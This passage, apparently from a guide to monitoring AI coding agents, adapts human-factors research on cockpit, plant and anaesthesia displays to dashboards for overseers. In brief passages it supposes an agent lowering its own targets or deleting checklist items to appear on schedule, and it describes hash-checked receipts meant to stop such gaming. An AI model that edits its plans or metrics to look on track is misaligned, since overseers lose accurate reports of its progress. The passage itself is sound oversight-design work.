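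The second column of figures is more worrying for anyone who wants to copy the deviation columns. With them, pilots noticed every fault but sometimes didn't identify it correctly. The difference in errors could be due to chance (p = 0.07, counting five of the conventional display's misses as errors), but shutting down a healthy engine is a serious mistake.

Summers suggests several causes. The display grouped the columns by engine, which confused eight of the twelve pilots, who were used to seeing the same reading for all three engines side by side. The pilots also had far more experience with conventional gauges. A column shows how far a reading is from normal but doesn't show the reading itself on a scale, so pilots had to consult the numbers to work out the problem. Some were also confused when a reading that was too low turned red. Two mistook an engine that was failing to start for one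 that was overheating.

Seven pilots chose display by exception as the easiest to use overall, four chose the conventional display and one chose the deviation columns. But four pilots disliked being left out of the monitoring with display by exception, and three complained that they couldn't see a trend developing before it reached 10 percent. Another difficulty for agents is that an empty screen looks the same whether every run is going well or the monitoring program has crashed.

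The third experiment suggests that words can work better than graphics. In *Engine Monitoring Display Study* (Hornsby, 1992), ten pilots flew with five versions of a Boeing engine display. Some versions added a message when a reading passed a caution or warning limit, some added a "monitor" message when a reading left its expected range, and some drew that range as a green band beside the scale.

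| Added to the conventional display | Average response time | Engine problems identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.6 seconds | 92% |
| Limit messages | About 14 seconds | 98% |
| Green bands | 12.2 seconds | 92% |
| Limit and "monitor" messages | 7.8 seconds | 82% |
| Green bands and both kinds of message | 6.7 seconds | 80% |

The response times can't be compared fairly across all the versions, because they were measured from the start of the fault and the pointer changed colour at different points. In the last three versions it changed as soon as the reading left its expected range, but in the first two it didn't change until the reading passed a limit. Between two versions that differed only in whether they had the bands, responses were about a second faster with the bands. Adding messages shortened response times by about five seconds in each of two comparisons where the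 colours changed at the same point. Hornsby notes that none of these paired differences was statistically significant. The pilots preferred the messages, rating the limit messages 4.6 out of 5 for usefulness and the bands 2.7, but the bands were small and a larger version might have done better.

Accuracy was lowest with the "monitor" messages, although these differences could also be due to chance. The messages often left out whether the reading was too high or too low, so pilots had to find the gauge before the simulator corrected the fault, five seconds after they pressed the button to report it. A message about an agent should therefore be complete. For example, "Run 7 has 41 tests passing, 4 fewer than planned" is more useful than "Check run 7".

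### Displaying the rules a process must obey

A deviation column shows departures only in quantities that someone has chosen to track. Ecological interface design is meant to reveal problems that nobody thought of in advance. Its displays show the relationships that govern a process alongside the individual readings. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* credits the approach to Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen, who wanted to help operators cope with complex systems and with events that the automation's designers hadn't anticipated.

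For a heated water tank, one of these is the material balance of water in and out. Heat has a similar balance:

change in heat = heat carried in + heat from the heater − heat carried out

A leak breaks the water balance because the tank loses water that doesn't leave through an outlet. A failed heater breaks the heat balance. The designer doesn't have to write a separate alarm for either fault, and a fault that nobody anticipated may also break one of the balances. A display could draw the inflow and outflow as two bars with a line joining their ends. If the line tilts while the water level stays the same, something is wrong, although the fault may be in a sensor.

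*Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* (Vicente, 1991) tested the idea with DURESS, a computer simulation of a plant with two water reservoirs. One display showed only the plant's physical state, while the other added functional information, meaning what the parts were accomplishing together. Experts in the relevant physics and novices watched the simulation during normal events, faults and random events, then diagnosed what had happened and recalled the state of the system. The recall test relies on earlier findings that experts remember situations in their own field well when the situations make sense to them. Vicente concluded that the fuller display can better support solving unfamiliar problems because it more closely matches how an expert thinks about the plant. This is only indirect evidence about operating a plant, since remembering its state is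 a different task from controlling it.

*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports a more direct test. For six months, participants started up, adjusted and shut down a later version of the simulation, DURESS II, and dealt with both routine and unusual faults. One group used an ecological display and the other a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. Individuals differed substantially, but overall the group with the ecological display detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and corrected them faster. The six months of practice make it less likely that the benefit came from novelty. But the displays differed in layout as well as content, so the balances may not account for all of the benefit.

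An agent's run has a few rules like these, such as test counts that have to add up, and a display can check them without knowing anything about the task. But no such rule determines how many tests an agent should have fixed by 10:30 or how many files it should have changed, so for these and most other things an overseer cares about, someone has to choose what to compare the run with.

### Choosing an expected value for an agent

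A plan is the most specific baseline. The agent fixing 50 tests in the first section was four tests behind its plan at 10:30. An overseer who has read and approved the plan will understand what that means. But an agent that discovers while working that a planned repair would break another feature should abandon that repair, and the display will show this good decision as a deviation. An agent can also carry out every step of a bad plan on time. A departure from the plan is a good reason to look at the trace, but it is weak evidence that the run is going badly.

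Budgets are easier to measure, and an agent can't easily distort the figures if a separate system counts the tokens. But a budget is a limit, and turning it into an expected value requires an assumption about pace. The simplest is that progress is proportional to token use. By 10:30 the agent had used half its tokens, so on that assumption 25 of the 50 tests should have been passing. In fact 41 were, 16 more than expected. Yet the agent had just used 300,000 tokens on one test and was on course to run out with eight tests still failing. The calculation included tests that had been easy to fix or had been passing from the start, which hid the fact that the agent was stuck.

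Comparable past runs can provide a more realistic curve. Suppose a team has records of 40 similar repairs, and when the agent had used half its budget, the middle half of those runs had between 43 and 47 of 50 tests passing. An agent with 41 passing at that point is somewhat behind, but not extraordinarily so. Past runs also show how much ordinary runs vary, so the designer can base the width of the normal range on evidence instead of using 10 percent for everything as Abbott did.

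The width of the normal range matters when an overseer has many columns to watch. Ten agents with eight measures each make 80 columns. If each normal range covers 95 percent of ordinary readings, about four columns will be outside their range at any moment even if nothing is wrong.

It is hard to decide which past runs are comparable with a new one. Requests to coding agents vary so much in length that an average over all of them would be a poor guide to any particular one. Runs by an older model, or on a different codebase, may be poor guides too, and a task that nobody has tried before has no past runs to compare with. Ordinary difficulties will look alarming if the records include only successful runs, while a failure that was common in earlier runs will look normal.

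A designer can also use a checklist of what has to be finished, with no deadlines. A checklist suits work whose pace is hard to predict, but it can't show that a run is late, and it omits anything its author forgot to include.

### Project Progress Desk

*Project Progress Desk* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checklist-based desktop program that shows dozens of coding projects on one screen, each with a percentage and a progress bar. About 30 members of their lab use it. An agent drafts a checklist for each project and weights each item by its share of the whole project. Different agents do the work, so they don't set the standard that the program measures them against. People can inspect the checklist.

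When an agent finishes a task, it writes a receipt that lists the result, the supporting files, anything blocking progress and the next step. The program accepts the receipt only if its items are on the current checklist and the files are inside the project and match their hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone alters the file. If a file changes after the program accepts the receipt, the program keeps the last valid figure and flags the project.

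The percentage is a weighted sum:

progress = sum over all items of (weight × fraction completed)

Ye and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated research project. One item calls for 30 baseline runs, which are experiments to compare a new method with. The item is worth 30 percent of the project, so each run is worth one percentage point. An agent's receipt raises the number of completed runs from 17 to 23.

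| Part of the project | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline runs | 17.0 | 23.0 |
| Other work backed by receipts | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Estimated work, not yet backed by receipts | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Total progress | 58.4% | 64.4% |

The 11.4 points come from an agent's October 30 estimate for work that no receipt covers yet. The bar shows them in a lighter shade, and the program keeps the date of the estimate. This is a good feature for any display that mixes measurements with guesses, because the overseer can see that nearly a fifth of the progress in the first column is an estimate.

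The figure of 64.4 percent is still less precise than it looks. Six runs add six points only because an agent decided that the item was worth 30 percent of the project. At 15 percent, they would have added three. The hash check shows that a file is the one the agent submitted, but someone has to open the file to find out whether the runs were done properly.

A weighted checklist can correct a misleading count. In one of the lab's real projects, a hardware design, the program calculated that the work was 25 percent complete, because integration and configuration were unfinished and a storage problem was blocking the quality tests. All 30 component checks had passed, so someone who saw only that count might have thought the project was nearly finished.

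Project Progress Desk compares finished work with the complete checklist, so it doesn't show whether a project is behind. A project at 64.4 percent could be ahead of schedule or behind it. To show a deviation in Abbott's sense, the display would also need the percentage expected by the current date. If the plan called for 70 percent, the project would be 5.6 percentage points behind.

There is also no controlled evidence yet that the program helps people. Ye and colleagues report that the lab that built it uses it daily to review overnight work and return to projects after time away. They plan to compare how users find blocked projects and choose what to work on next with the program and with an ordinary project table. That would test the overview as a whole, but a separate comparison would be needed to show whether the receipts or the lighter shading improve decisions.

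### When the expected value moves

In Summers's engine experiments, the same model simulated the engines and predicted their readings, so any deviation had to come from a deliberately introduced fault. Real engines wear out, and a worn engine may differ from the prediction without needing attention. Any team using agents will also see deviations that don't need attention. Summers proposed either a model that allows for ageing or one that monitors the engine and adjusts itself as the engine changes. A self-adjusting model would prevent some false alarms, but it might also learn to treat a slowly developing fault as normal.

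The same thing can happen if a display compares each agent with its own recent average. Suppose the number of tokens an agent uses per repair rises by 5 percent a week, and the display compares each week with the one before. The deviation is always 5 percent, which is within Abbott's green range, so the column never turns yellow, even though the agent is using more than twice as many tokens per repair after 15 weeks.

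Plans and checklists can change much faster, particularly if the agent can edit them. An agent that is four tests behind can lower its target from 45 to 41 and be back on schedule. Removing an item from a checklist has a similar effect. If a project is at 64.4 percent and someone deletes an untouched item worth 10 percent, rescaling the remaining 90 percent to 100 raises progress to 71.6 percent without any new work. Such edits may be reasonable, because requirements change, but the overseer should be able to distinguish them from progress.

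One solution is to keep the original plan or checklist and show how far the run deviates from both the original and the current version. In the example, the display would show the run on schedule against the revised plan and four tests behind the plan the overseer approved. For comparisons with past runs, the display can keep a fixed reference set, such as all the repairs from one month with one version of the model, beside the recent average.

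A fixed reference also goes out of date. If a new model needs half as many tokens for the same work, even a run that wastes a third of its tokens will look efficient by the old standard. The overseer or someone else on the team, never the agent, should then replace the reference set. The display should record the date and reason for the change so that a sudden return to normal doesn't look like an improvement in the work.

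## Showing trends and rates

The pilots in Summers's experiment who disliked display by exception wanted to see which way a reading was heading before it moved far from its expected value. Overseers of agents often want the same thing. An agent that is four tests behind its plan probably needs no help if it is catching up, but it might need help if it was on schedule twenty minutes ago.

To show a trend, a designer has to decide how far back to look, how much to smooth the readings, what to divide by, and whether to display a graph, an arrow or a number. Each choice can change what the overseer concludes from the same data.

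### Noise and delay

Suppose an agent is repairing a large codebase while a separate program runs all the tests once a minute and counts the failures. Some of the tests fail at random, so the count varies even when the agent does nothing. Suppose also that this random variation has a standard deviation *s* (how far readings typically stray from their average) of 5 failures, which is what a hundred tests that each fail half the time would produce.

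A rate needs at least two readings, and each brings its own error. If the errors are independent, their variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, add up:

variance of the difference = s² + s² = 2s²

The standard deviation of the difference is therefore s × √2, or 7.1 failures. Since the readings are a minute apart, a rate calculated from two adjacent ones has an error of 7.1 failures per minute.

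If the agent is really removing one failure per minute, which is good progress, the error is seven times as large as the rate. Assuming the errors follow a bell curve, the displayed rate will have the wrong sign about 44 percent of the time, so almost every other minute the overseer will think the agent is breaking things.

Using more readings helps a lot. A least-squares line is the straight line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the readings, and its slope is an estimate of the trend. For *n* readings taken a minute apart, the slope has an error of

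s × √(12 / (n × (n² − 1)))

With ten readings, the error in the slope is 0.55 failures per minute, and the slope has the wrong sign less than 4 percent of the time. Most of the improvement comes from covering a longer period, because comparing only the first and last readings, which are nine minutes apart, already reduces the error to 0.79.

The drawback is that the slope takes time to reflect a change. If the agent stops making progress for a while and then starts breaking one test per minute, readings from before the change stay in the window for nine minutes. The slope shows only 15 percent of the new trend after two minutes, half after 4.5 minutes, and all of it after nine.

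| Readings in the window | Error of the rate, per minute | Time until the display shows half of a new trend |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.1 | 0.5 minutes |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 0.55 | 4.5 minutes |
| 20 | 0.19 | 9.5 minutes |
| 30 | 0.11 | 14.5 minutes |

Going from ten readings to twenty cuts the error to about a third and roughly doubles the delay. The best row depends on the smallest change in the rate that the overseer would act on and how long they can wait to learn of it. If they would act on one new failure per minute and can wait ten minutes, ten readings are barely enough, because the new trend will still be less than twice the size of the error. If they have to react within a minute, none of the rows will work, and the display needs a fixed limit or an approval request instead of a trend.

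Measuring more often can reduce the error without adding delay. Running the tests every 30 seconds would give 19 readings in the same nine minutes and reduce the error to 0.42. But this works only if the errors are independent. A test that fails because a server is down will probably fail again 30 seconds later, so the second reading adds very little.

A calculated trend may be slow to show a change, but overseers may be no faster at noticing one themselves. In one study, five anaesthetists looked at 40 computer-generated series of blood pressures, each of which was stable at first and then moved to a new value. They detected 85 percent of the changes, after an average of 162 seconds. A simple trend-detecting algorithm, at its best setting, detected 94 percent after an average of 140 seconds. The differences weren't statistically significant, but only one of the five anaesthetists did better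 than the algorithm.

### Counts that only go up

The formulas above don't suit a running total of tokens or money. The total is exact, but its rate of increase is noisy because the work varies. For example, a call that reads a large file uses far more tokens than one that lists a folder. If the amount used per minute has a standard deviation of σ, and each minute is independent of the others, the average rate over *T* minutes has a standard error of σ / √T.

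For an agent whose use varies by 8,000 tokens from one minute to the next, the error in the estimated rate is about 2,500 tokens per minute over a ten-minute window and 1,500 over half an hour. Subtracting the total at the start of the window from the total at the end and dividing by the time is both the simplest method and the best one here. Fitting a least-squares line to the running total does slightly worse, because every burst of use stays in all the later readings, so their errors aren't independent.

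This helps to choose between the two forecasts in the first section. The agent there seemed likely to run out of tokens at 11:20 based on its average rate over the last half hour, but at 10:55 based on the last ten minutes. It had used 5,000 tokens per minute for twenty minutes and then 20,000 per minute for ten. With the noise assumed here, the increase of 15,000 is nearly five times its error, so it is unlikely to be chance and the overseer should plan for 10:55. The evidence is weaker if bursts come in clusters, as they do when an agent reads a dozen files in a row.

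Errors are harder to turn into a rate because there are usually few of them. If an agent's tool calls fail at random moments, the standard deviation of the number of failures in any period is about the square root of that number. Four failures in ten minutes therefore have a standard deviation of about two, and it would take about a hundred failures to measure the rate to within 10 percent. A display that reports "0.4 errors per minute" with an upward arrow suggests more precision than the data support. "4 errors in the last 10 minutes" is just as short and lets the overseer see how little evidence there is.

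### What smoothing hides

Smoothing reduces the noise in the plotted values themselves. A moving average replaces each reading with the average of, say, the last nine, which cuts independent noise to a third. Exponential smoothing gives the newest readings the most weight:

new smoothed value = α × latest reading + (1 − α) × previous smoothed value

Exponential smoothing with α set to 0.2 reduces noise by the same amount as a nine-reading moving average. When the readings rise steadily, both lag by four readings.

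Moving averages and exponential smoothing behave differently after a spike. If one reading is $45 above the rest, a nine-minute moving average jumps by $5, stays there for nine minutes and then drops by $5. The drop happens only because the old reading has left the window, but it looks like a recovery. Exponential smoothing jumps by $9 and then fades gradually, which is less misleading. Taking the median of the last five readings removes a lone spike completely. This helps if the spike was a measuring error, but if the agent really did spend the extra $45, the overseer would not see it on the graph.

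Averaging over longer blocks of time has a similar effect. *Exploring clinician preferences for visualizing wearable health data* shows one person's energy use at three levels of detail. In 15-minute averages, Sunday includes both light and moderate activity, while Monday is mostly light. Hourly averages vary less and give a broader overview, and averages for the morning, afternoon and evening show only a simplified daily pattern. An agent that spends heavily for five minutes and then waits for 55 would look economical in hourly averages.

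Proma (2025) notes that averaging clarifies the signal in crowded charts, but that nobody had systematically studied how it affects people's decisions. Without better guidance, designers can show the original readings in a paler shade behind the smoothed line, so the overseer can see how much the line leaves out.

### Per minute, per token or per action

The choice of unit can reverse a trend. In the example below, an agent spends ten minutes making quick edits and then ten minutes mostly waiting for a slow program.

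| | First ten minutes | Next ten minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 40 | 5 | |
| Tokens used | 80,000 | 20,000 | |
| Failed tool calls | 4 | 2 | |
| Failures per minute | 0.4 | 0.2 | Halved |
| Failures per 100,000 tokens | 5 | 10 | Doubled |
| Failures per 100 tool calls | 10 | 40 | Quadrupled |

All three rates are correct. A rate per minute is useful for deciding how soon to intervene, since the overseer's time passes in minutes, and a rate per token is useful for budget decisions. A rate per action comes closest of the three to measuring how well the agent is working, because it doesn't improve when the agent is just waiting. But the last figure in the table is based on five calls, so the underlying failure rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 77 percent, and the increase from the first ten minutes could easily be chance.

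A designer can avoid such small samples by measuring the window in actions, for example by showing failures among the last 50 tool calls. The noise then stays about the same whether the agent is busy or slow. But the figure stops changing if the agent hangs, so the display should also show when the last action took place.

### Graph, arrow or number

A number takes up the least space but gives no history, and an arrow gives only a direction. A graph also shows when a change began and how much the readings normally vary. Most experiments comparing these formats come from medicine, where anaesthetists watch a patient's heart rate, blood pressure and other readings for hours.

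Kennedy, Merry and colleagues (2009) ran five simulations in which anaesthetists from two hospitals watched a screen and indicated when they first noticed a change in each reading. The anaesthetists noticed changes sooner when past values appeared as graphs rather than numbers, though they were no more accurate. This advantage disappeared when both formats showed the same number of data points. The graphs may have helped only because they fit more history into the same space.

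The anaesthetists also took longer when there were more readings to watch or when the graphs were less tall. An agent dashboard with a table of thirty rows, each containing a graph the height of a line of text, may therefore lose much of the speed that makes graphs worth using.

Schutz compared three types of graph in 1961 and recommended line graphs, followed closely by vertical bar graphs. Missing data and irrelevant points both made people perform worse. Agent data will often have gaps, since an agent that is waiting for an answer produces no new readings.

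A display can also show the rate of change directly, so that people don't have to judge it from the slope. *Comparing Rate-of-Change Cues in Trend Displays for a Process Control System* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2011) added the rate to trend graphs in a simulated plant, either as a number or as a line. Performance improved, and the line helped most. The operators were undergraduates, so it is unclear how much professionals would gain.

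Trend cues have also helped experienced doctors, at least in a simulated operating room. Twenty-two anaesthesiologists worked through six scenarios, using a standard display and one that added a visual cue based on trends. With the cue, they detected changes 14.4 seconds sooner on average and missed 0.23 fewer events per scenario, or about one fewer in every four scenarios. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 2 to 26 seconds and 0.02 to 0.44 events.

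*Visual metaphors on anaesthesia monitors do not improve anaesthetists' performance* (van Amsterdam, Cnossen and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which trend arrows made no difference. Thirty-two anaesthetists and trainees viewed monitor screenshots of a patient with one of ten complications and gave a diagnosis and a treatment. One monitor was standard, another drew each reading as a rectangle inside a frame that marked its normal size, and a third added arrows for the direction of change. The participants were no faster or more accurate with the arrows than without them, and they misidentified 40 percent of the complications overall.

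A difference in task could explain why these two results seem to conflict. The 22 anaesthesiologists had to notice changes as a scenario unfolded, which is what trend cues are meant to help with. The screenshots showed a complication that was already present, and participants had to identify it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that the values on the monitor were enough to identify every complication, so the arrows had little to add. Similarly, in an experiment on chemical plant control, a display that predicted when critical alarms would go off helped people reach a diagnosis sooner but didn't make them more likely to find the right cause.

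People can choose actions better from text than from graphs. Law, Freer and colleagues (2005), in *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data*, gave 40 nurses and doctors from neonatal intensive care a series of medical scenarios and a list of 18 possible actions. Half of the scenarios were presented as trend graphs, and half as short texts in which two experts described about 40 minutes of the same kind of data without interpreting it. Staff chose more of the appropriate actions with the text and took no longer, yet most preferred the graphs.

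To describe 40 minutes in a paragraph, the experts had to decide which movements mattered and which were noise, even if they avoided saying what the movements meant. Staff who saw the graphs had to make those decisions themselves, so the result doesn't show that prose is a better format in general. Law and colleagues suggested that computers might one day write such descriptions. Language models can now do so, but the benefit would depend on whether they chose what to include as well as the experts did.

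### The Trendicon

The Trendicon is a symbol meant to combine the compactness of an arrow with some of the content of a graph. Smallman and Cook describe it as a way for one person to watch many readings in a process plant. A black bar extends from a centre line to show how far the reading is above or below normal, much as in a deviation display. A triangle shows the direction of recent change, and lines behind it, called "jet trails", show its speed. A bold outline means the reading is getting worse, and the fill changes from grey to yellow or red at the alarm limits.

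The bold outline is the most useful part of Trendicons. On a trend graph, a rising line is bad if the reading is already too high and good if it is too low, so viewers have to consider slope and position together for every graph on the screen. With Trendicons, they can just look for bold outlines.

*Displays for Effective Human-Agent Teaming* (Cook, Rieth and Ngo, 2015) summarises a first experiment in which people monitored 4, 12 or 24 changing indicators. They caught most problems before the reading became critical when they used Trendicons, but mostly afterwards when they used numbers or trend graphs. One person could oversee an estimated five times as many indicators in time with Trendicons, although participants underestimated the symbol at first.

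Cook and colleagues then tested still screens with 24 students, who played the supervisor of 24 robot vacuum cleaners. The students had to pick the robot whose energy use was closest to a critical limit, pick the one that would cross a limit next, and rank the next three to cross. They were more accurate with Trendicons than with plain trend graphs on all three tasks.

The plain graph was a weak comparison, however, and Cook and colleagues also built a better one with a deviation bar and a forecast. A program fitted a least-squares line to the last ten points and shaded the indicator darker the sooner that line would reach a limit. These graphs matched the original Trendicons on some measures and did better on others, including speed and accuracy in choosing the second and third robots to cross. Adding the same forecast to the Trendicon improved it too, and students were then faster at picking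 the next robot to cross than with the improved graphs. Designers who already have graphs may gain more from adding a forecast than from replacing them with a new symbol.

Forecasting was easier in this experiment than it would be with agents. Every developing problem followed a steady slope, and the researchers worked out the correct answers by fitting straight lines, which is nearly what the program did for the students. An agent's rate of progress often changes, for instance when one repair makes six tests pass at once. The people who tested the Trendicon also had a stake in it. *Graphical Process Variable Trend Monitoring for a Process Control System* (Nixon, Cook and colleagues, 2021), the European patent for a symbol of this kind, lists Cook and Smallman among the inventors. The patent belongs to Fisher-Rosemount Systems, which helped pay for the first experiment.

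A display can mark a trend as worsening only if one direction is known to be bad. The bad direction is usually clear for failing tests and failed tool calls, but not for tokens per minute or lines of code changed. A sudden rise in either of those may mean that the agent is stuck, or that it has found the problem and is fixing it. For such quantities, the display should show the direction without the bold outline.

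### Trends at the bedside

Seeing a change sooner matters only if it leads to a better result. In *A randomized, controlled trial of computerized physiologic trend monitoring* (1998), Cunningham, Deere and colleagues tested whether it does in a 12-cot neonatal intensive care unit. From January 1991 to September 1993, they randomly assigned premature and seriously ill newborns to one of four groups for the first week of life. Staff always saw trend data for one group, never for another, and on alternate days for the other two.

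The trial measured a great deal:

- In the short term, it recorded how much colloid (a fluid that supports the circulation) each baby received, how many blood gas tests staff took, and ultrasound measurements of blood flow in the brain.
- In the medium term, it recorded time on a ventilator, time on extra oxygen, deaths, time to death or discharge, and the results of a brain scan at discharge.
- In the long term, it assessed the children's development between the ages of one and four.

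None of these measures showed a significant benefit. Staff accepted the system and said it improved their understanding of newborn physiology. Eleven percent of parents said the system made them more anxious.

A later trial was more encouraging. Moorman, Carlo and colleagues (2011), in *Mortality reduction by heart rate characteristic monitoring*, randomised 3,003 very small newborns in nine units. A computer calculated each baby's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, over the next 24 hours, as a multiple of the average risk. For half of the babies, staff could see the current score and a graph of the last five days. In that group 8.1 percent died, compared with 10.2 percent of the other babies (p = 0.04). But the trial's main outcome was days alive and off a ventilator, and the difference there, 95.9 days out of 120 compared with 93.6, could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

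The two trials differed in what they displayed. According to *Heart rate analysis in neonatal sepsis*, the average heart rate in the later trial rose only from 159 to 160 beats per minute around the time of diagnosis, while the risk score rose visibly. The warning sign was that the pattern of beats became less variable, apart from brief slowdowns. A trend line of the average heart rate would have been almost flat, whatever time window it covered. Tokens per minute can be just as uninformative about an agent that repeats the same failing command at a steady pace. A count of repeated commands would be more useful to plot.

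Even an informative trend may not help. In 2026, Keim‐Malpass, Ratcliffe and Clark reported a trial of 10,422 patient visits on a heart ward, using a display that showed how each patient's estimated risk was changing. Patients with a large spike in risk stayed in hospital twice as long (6.8 days instead of 3.4), so the risk estimates did identify sicker patients, but the display didn't improve outcomes. The comparison wasn't clean, because clinicians moved 11 percent of patients into or out of the beds that had the display, and tended to move sicker patients into them.

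The lack of a required response does not by itself explain the result on the heart ward, because staff did not have to act on the newborns' risk score either. *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine* stresses that the newborn trial had no alerts, thresholds or mandated actions. But staff had learned that when the score rose, they should go to the bedside, examine the baby and consider blood tests. When they could see the score, they took 10 percent more blood cultures, and babies who developed sepsis were less likely to die within 30 days (10.0 percent against 16.1 percent).

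A gain in the simulator might disappear on a ward for other reasons too. Fourteen seconds can matter during an operation, but much less when an illness develops over a day and nurses, alarms and laboratory tests offer other chances to notice it. The simulation also ends when someone detects the change, while staff on a ward still have to find the cause and have a treatment that works. And a trial can miss a real benefit. If the staff in Cunningham's unit learned from the trend displays, they may also have taken better care of the babies who didn't have them, making the groups look alike.

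Overseers of agents also have other ways to notice trouble, and a faster warning won't help those who don't know how to respond. The staff who watched the newborns' risk score knew what to check when it rose. A graph of an agent's spending could come with instructions on what to check. For example, if the rate of spending doubles for ten minutes, the overseer might open the last twenty tool calls and pause the run if the agent is repeating commands without making progress.

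## Showing what changed since the overseer last looked

An overseer who comes back after half an hour may want to know whether the agent deleted anything. A display can show this in a change log, which lists the significant events it has detected, such as deletions, new permissions and rewritten plans. A graph of spending is little help for this purpose. The best-tested change log comes from naval command. It performed very well in its designers' experiments, but did some harm when another group tested it.

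### A table linked to the map

Change History Explicit is a tool for people who watch aircraft on a map for signs of a threat. Software monitors properties of each aircraft, such as its course, speed and altitude. When one of these changes significantly, the tool adds a row to a table beside the map with the time, the aircraft's number and a few words about the change. Clicking a row circles the aircraft on the map and highlights any other rows about it, and clicking an aircraft highlights its rows. Users can sort the table by time, aircraft or type of change.

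Smallman and St. John, in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, review two experiments. In the first, undergraduates had to identify the most threatening changes, both while watching the map and after returning from a minute of mental arithmetic. Some had 13 aircraft to watch and others had 40. There were four displays:

- the map alone, with tools similar to those navy operators had
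- the map and a plain table of changes in order of time, which users couldn't sort and which had no links to the map
- the same plain table, plus a red circle on the map around each aircraft that had changed
- the map and the linked, sortable table

People with only the map correctly identified 34 percent of the critical changes, and their confidence in their ability fell by 26 percent after they tried the task. The plain table helped, but users had to find each aircraft on the map themselves and combine separate rows about the same aircraft. Adding circles to the map did not help further. The circles all looked the same, so they showed where a change had happened but not what it was or which to check first.

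With 40 aircraft on the map, people identified changes 80 percent faster with the linked table than with the map alone, and 40 percent faster than with the circles. Their confidence also rose after they used it. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from the links and how much from the sorting, because the plain table had neither. Both are easy to include in an agent's log, where each row can link to the step in the trace that caused the change.

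### Watching the missed period again

*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, by St. John, Smallman and Manes, describes the second experiment in detail. The 35 participants, some of them from the researchers' own company, monitored about 50 aircraft in three 15-minute sessions. Five times per session, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while they rated their workload. Each session had about 36 significant changes, and participants had to report which aircraft had changed and how. Each person used one of five displays.

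| Display | Help with changes | Changes detected |
|---|---|---|
| Map alone | None | 60% |
| Fast replay | Replayed the interruption at 20 times normal speed | 60% |
| Marked replay | Also added a red triangle and a sound at each change | Almost 80% |
| Lasting markers | Red triangles that stayed until the user reported the change | More than with either replay |
| Linked table | One row per change | 100% |

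The fast replay showed a two-minute interruption in six seconds, but people still had to spot the changes by eye. People with the replay took an average of 32 seconds to report a change that had happened while they were away, compared with 23 seconds for people with only the map and 10 seconds for those with the linked table. They still used the replay more than 30 times per session, although there were only five interruptions.

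With the lasting markers, people could see which aircraft had changed but often had to guess how, and they made more errors than with any other display. A coloured dot beside an agent's name would also leave an overseer guessing what had changed, so the display should describe the change too.

The linked table's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the table listed the very changes that participants had to report. They mostly had to work through the list, and the experiment shows that people can do this quickly and accurately. The simulation's software could detect every one of these changes, but a real log will omit any change that its detectors miss.

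Replay may also work better as a timeline of events that people can choose from. Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, objected that the earlier tool neither highlighted events nor let people choose which ones to watch, although the marked version did highlight them. They built a timeline with an icon for each event, for people supervising four simulated drones. Clicking an icon showed the map as it was at that moment. After interruptions of about two minutes, students with a timeline detected 90 percent of events and those without one detected 75 percent, but this was only a trend among nine students. When the situation was complex, those who could only jump between events tended to recover faster than those who could also play an animation.

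In a later study, *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks* (Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings, 2014), an interactive timeline helped people acting as mission commanders recover from interruptions faster and more accurately. A recording of an agent's run will probably be most useful if it works the same way, with each row in the change log opening the recording at the moment of that change.

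### The same table alongside other work

In the two experiments on Change History Explicit, participants' main task was to find changes, and they had no other task while the map was on the screen. *Supporting dynamic change detection* (Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2016) tested a copy of the tool on people who had other tasks to do at the same time.

In their first experiment, 51 students played a radar operator on a warship. They checked five attributes of every aircraft to classify it as non-hostile, uncertain or hostile. They also had to judge how soon each hostile aircraft would reach the ship, and to shoot down the hostile ones with only one missile in the air at a time. Some aircraft turned hostile after they first appeared. Each four-minute scenario had eight of these critical changes and 25 changes that didn't matter, and the table listed them all.

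In the second experiment, 39 other students had the same table, but the software classified the aircraft for them. They only had to press a button when an aircraft turned hostile.

| | With other tasks, no table | With other tasks, table | Detection only, no table | Detection only, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 26 | 25 | 20 | 19 |
| Critical changes missed | 13.2% | 14.9% | More | Fewer |
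| Mental load, out of 10 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Time spent looking at the table | | 2.4% | | 11.5% |

When detection was the only task, students with the table missed significantly fewer changes, found them faster and reported a lower mental load. When they also had the other tasks, the table didn't help them detect changes. The small increase in misses could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30), but more aircraft hit the ship (p = 0.008) and the students reported a higher mental load (p = 0.02). They also missed more of the changes they had looked at (p = 0.003).

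The two miss rates from the first experiment are probably too low. Any action on an aircraft within 15 seconds of its change counted as a detection, and students were constantly clicking on aircraft for other reasons. Vallières and colleagues suspect that this hid some misses, because students without the table missed many more changes in the second experiment, even though they had less to do. The number of hits on the ship doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that the table did harm.

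### Looking without registering

Vallières and colleagues distinguish two ways people can miss a change: never looking at it, and looking at it without registering it. Comparing an aircraft with how they remember it takes attention that other work may be using.

An eye tracker let the researchers separate the two. Students looked at nearly nine in ten of the critical changes within 15 seconds, with or without the table. When students with the table missed a change they had looked at, they had spent 1.1 seconds looking at it, about half of that in the table, compared with 0.7 seconds for students without the table. The table measurement is imprecise because any glance within 50 pixels of a row counted as looking at that change, and some of those glances may have been meant for a neighbouring row.

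The table could do harm even though people looked at it only 2.4 percent of the time. Vallières and colleagues suggest that deciding when to check it is extra work, and that overloaded people take in less of what is in front of them. The experiment supports this explanation only indirectly. The table also made the radar picture slightly smaller, but the researchers think this had a negligible effect.

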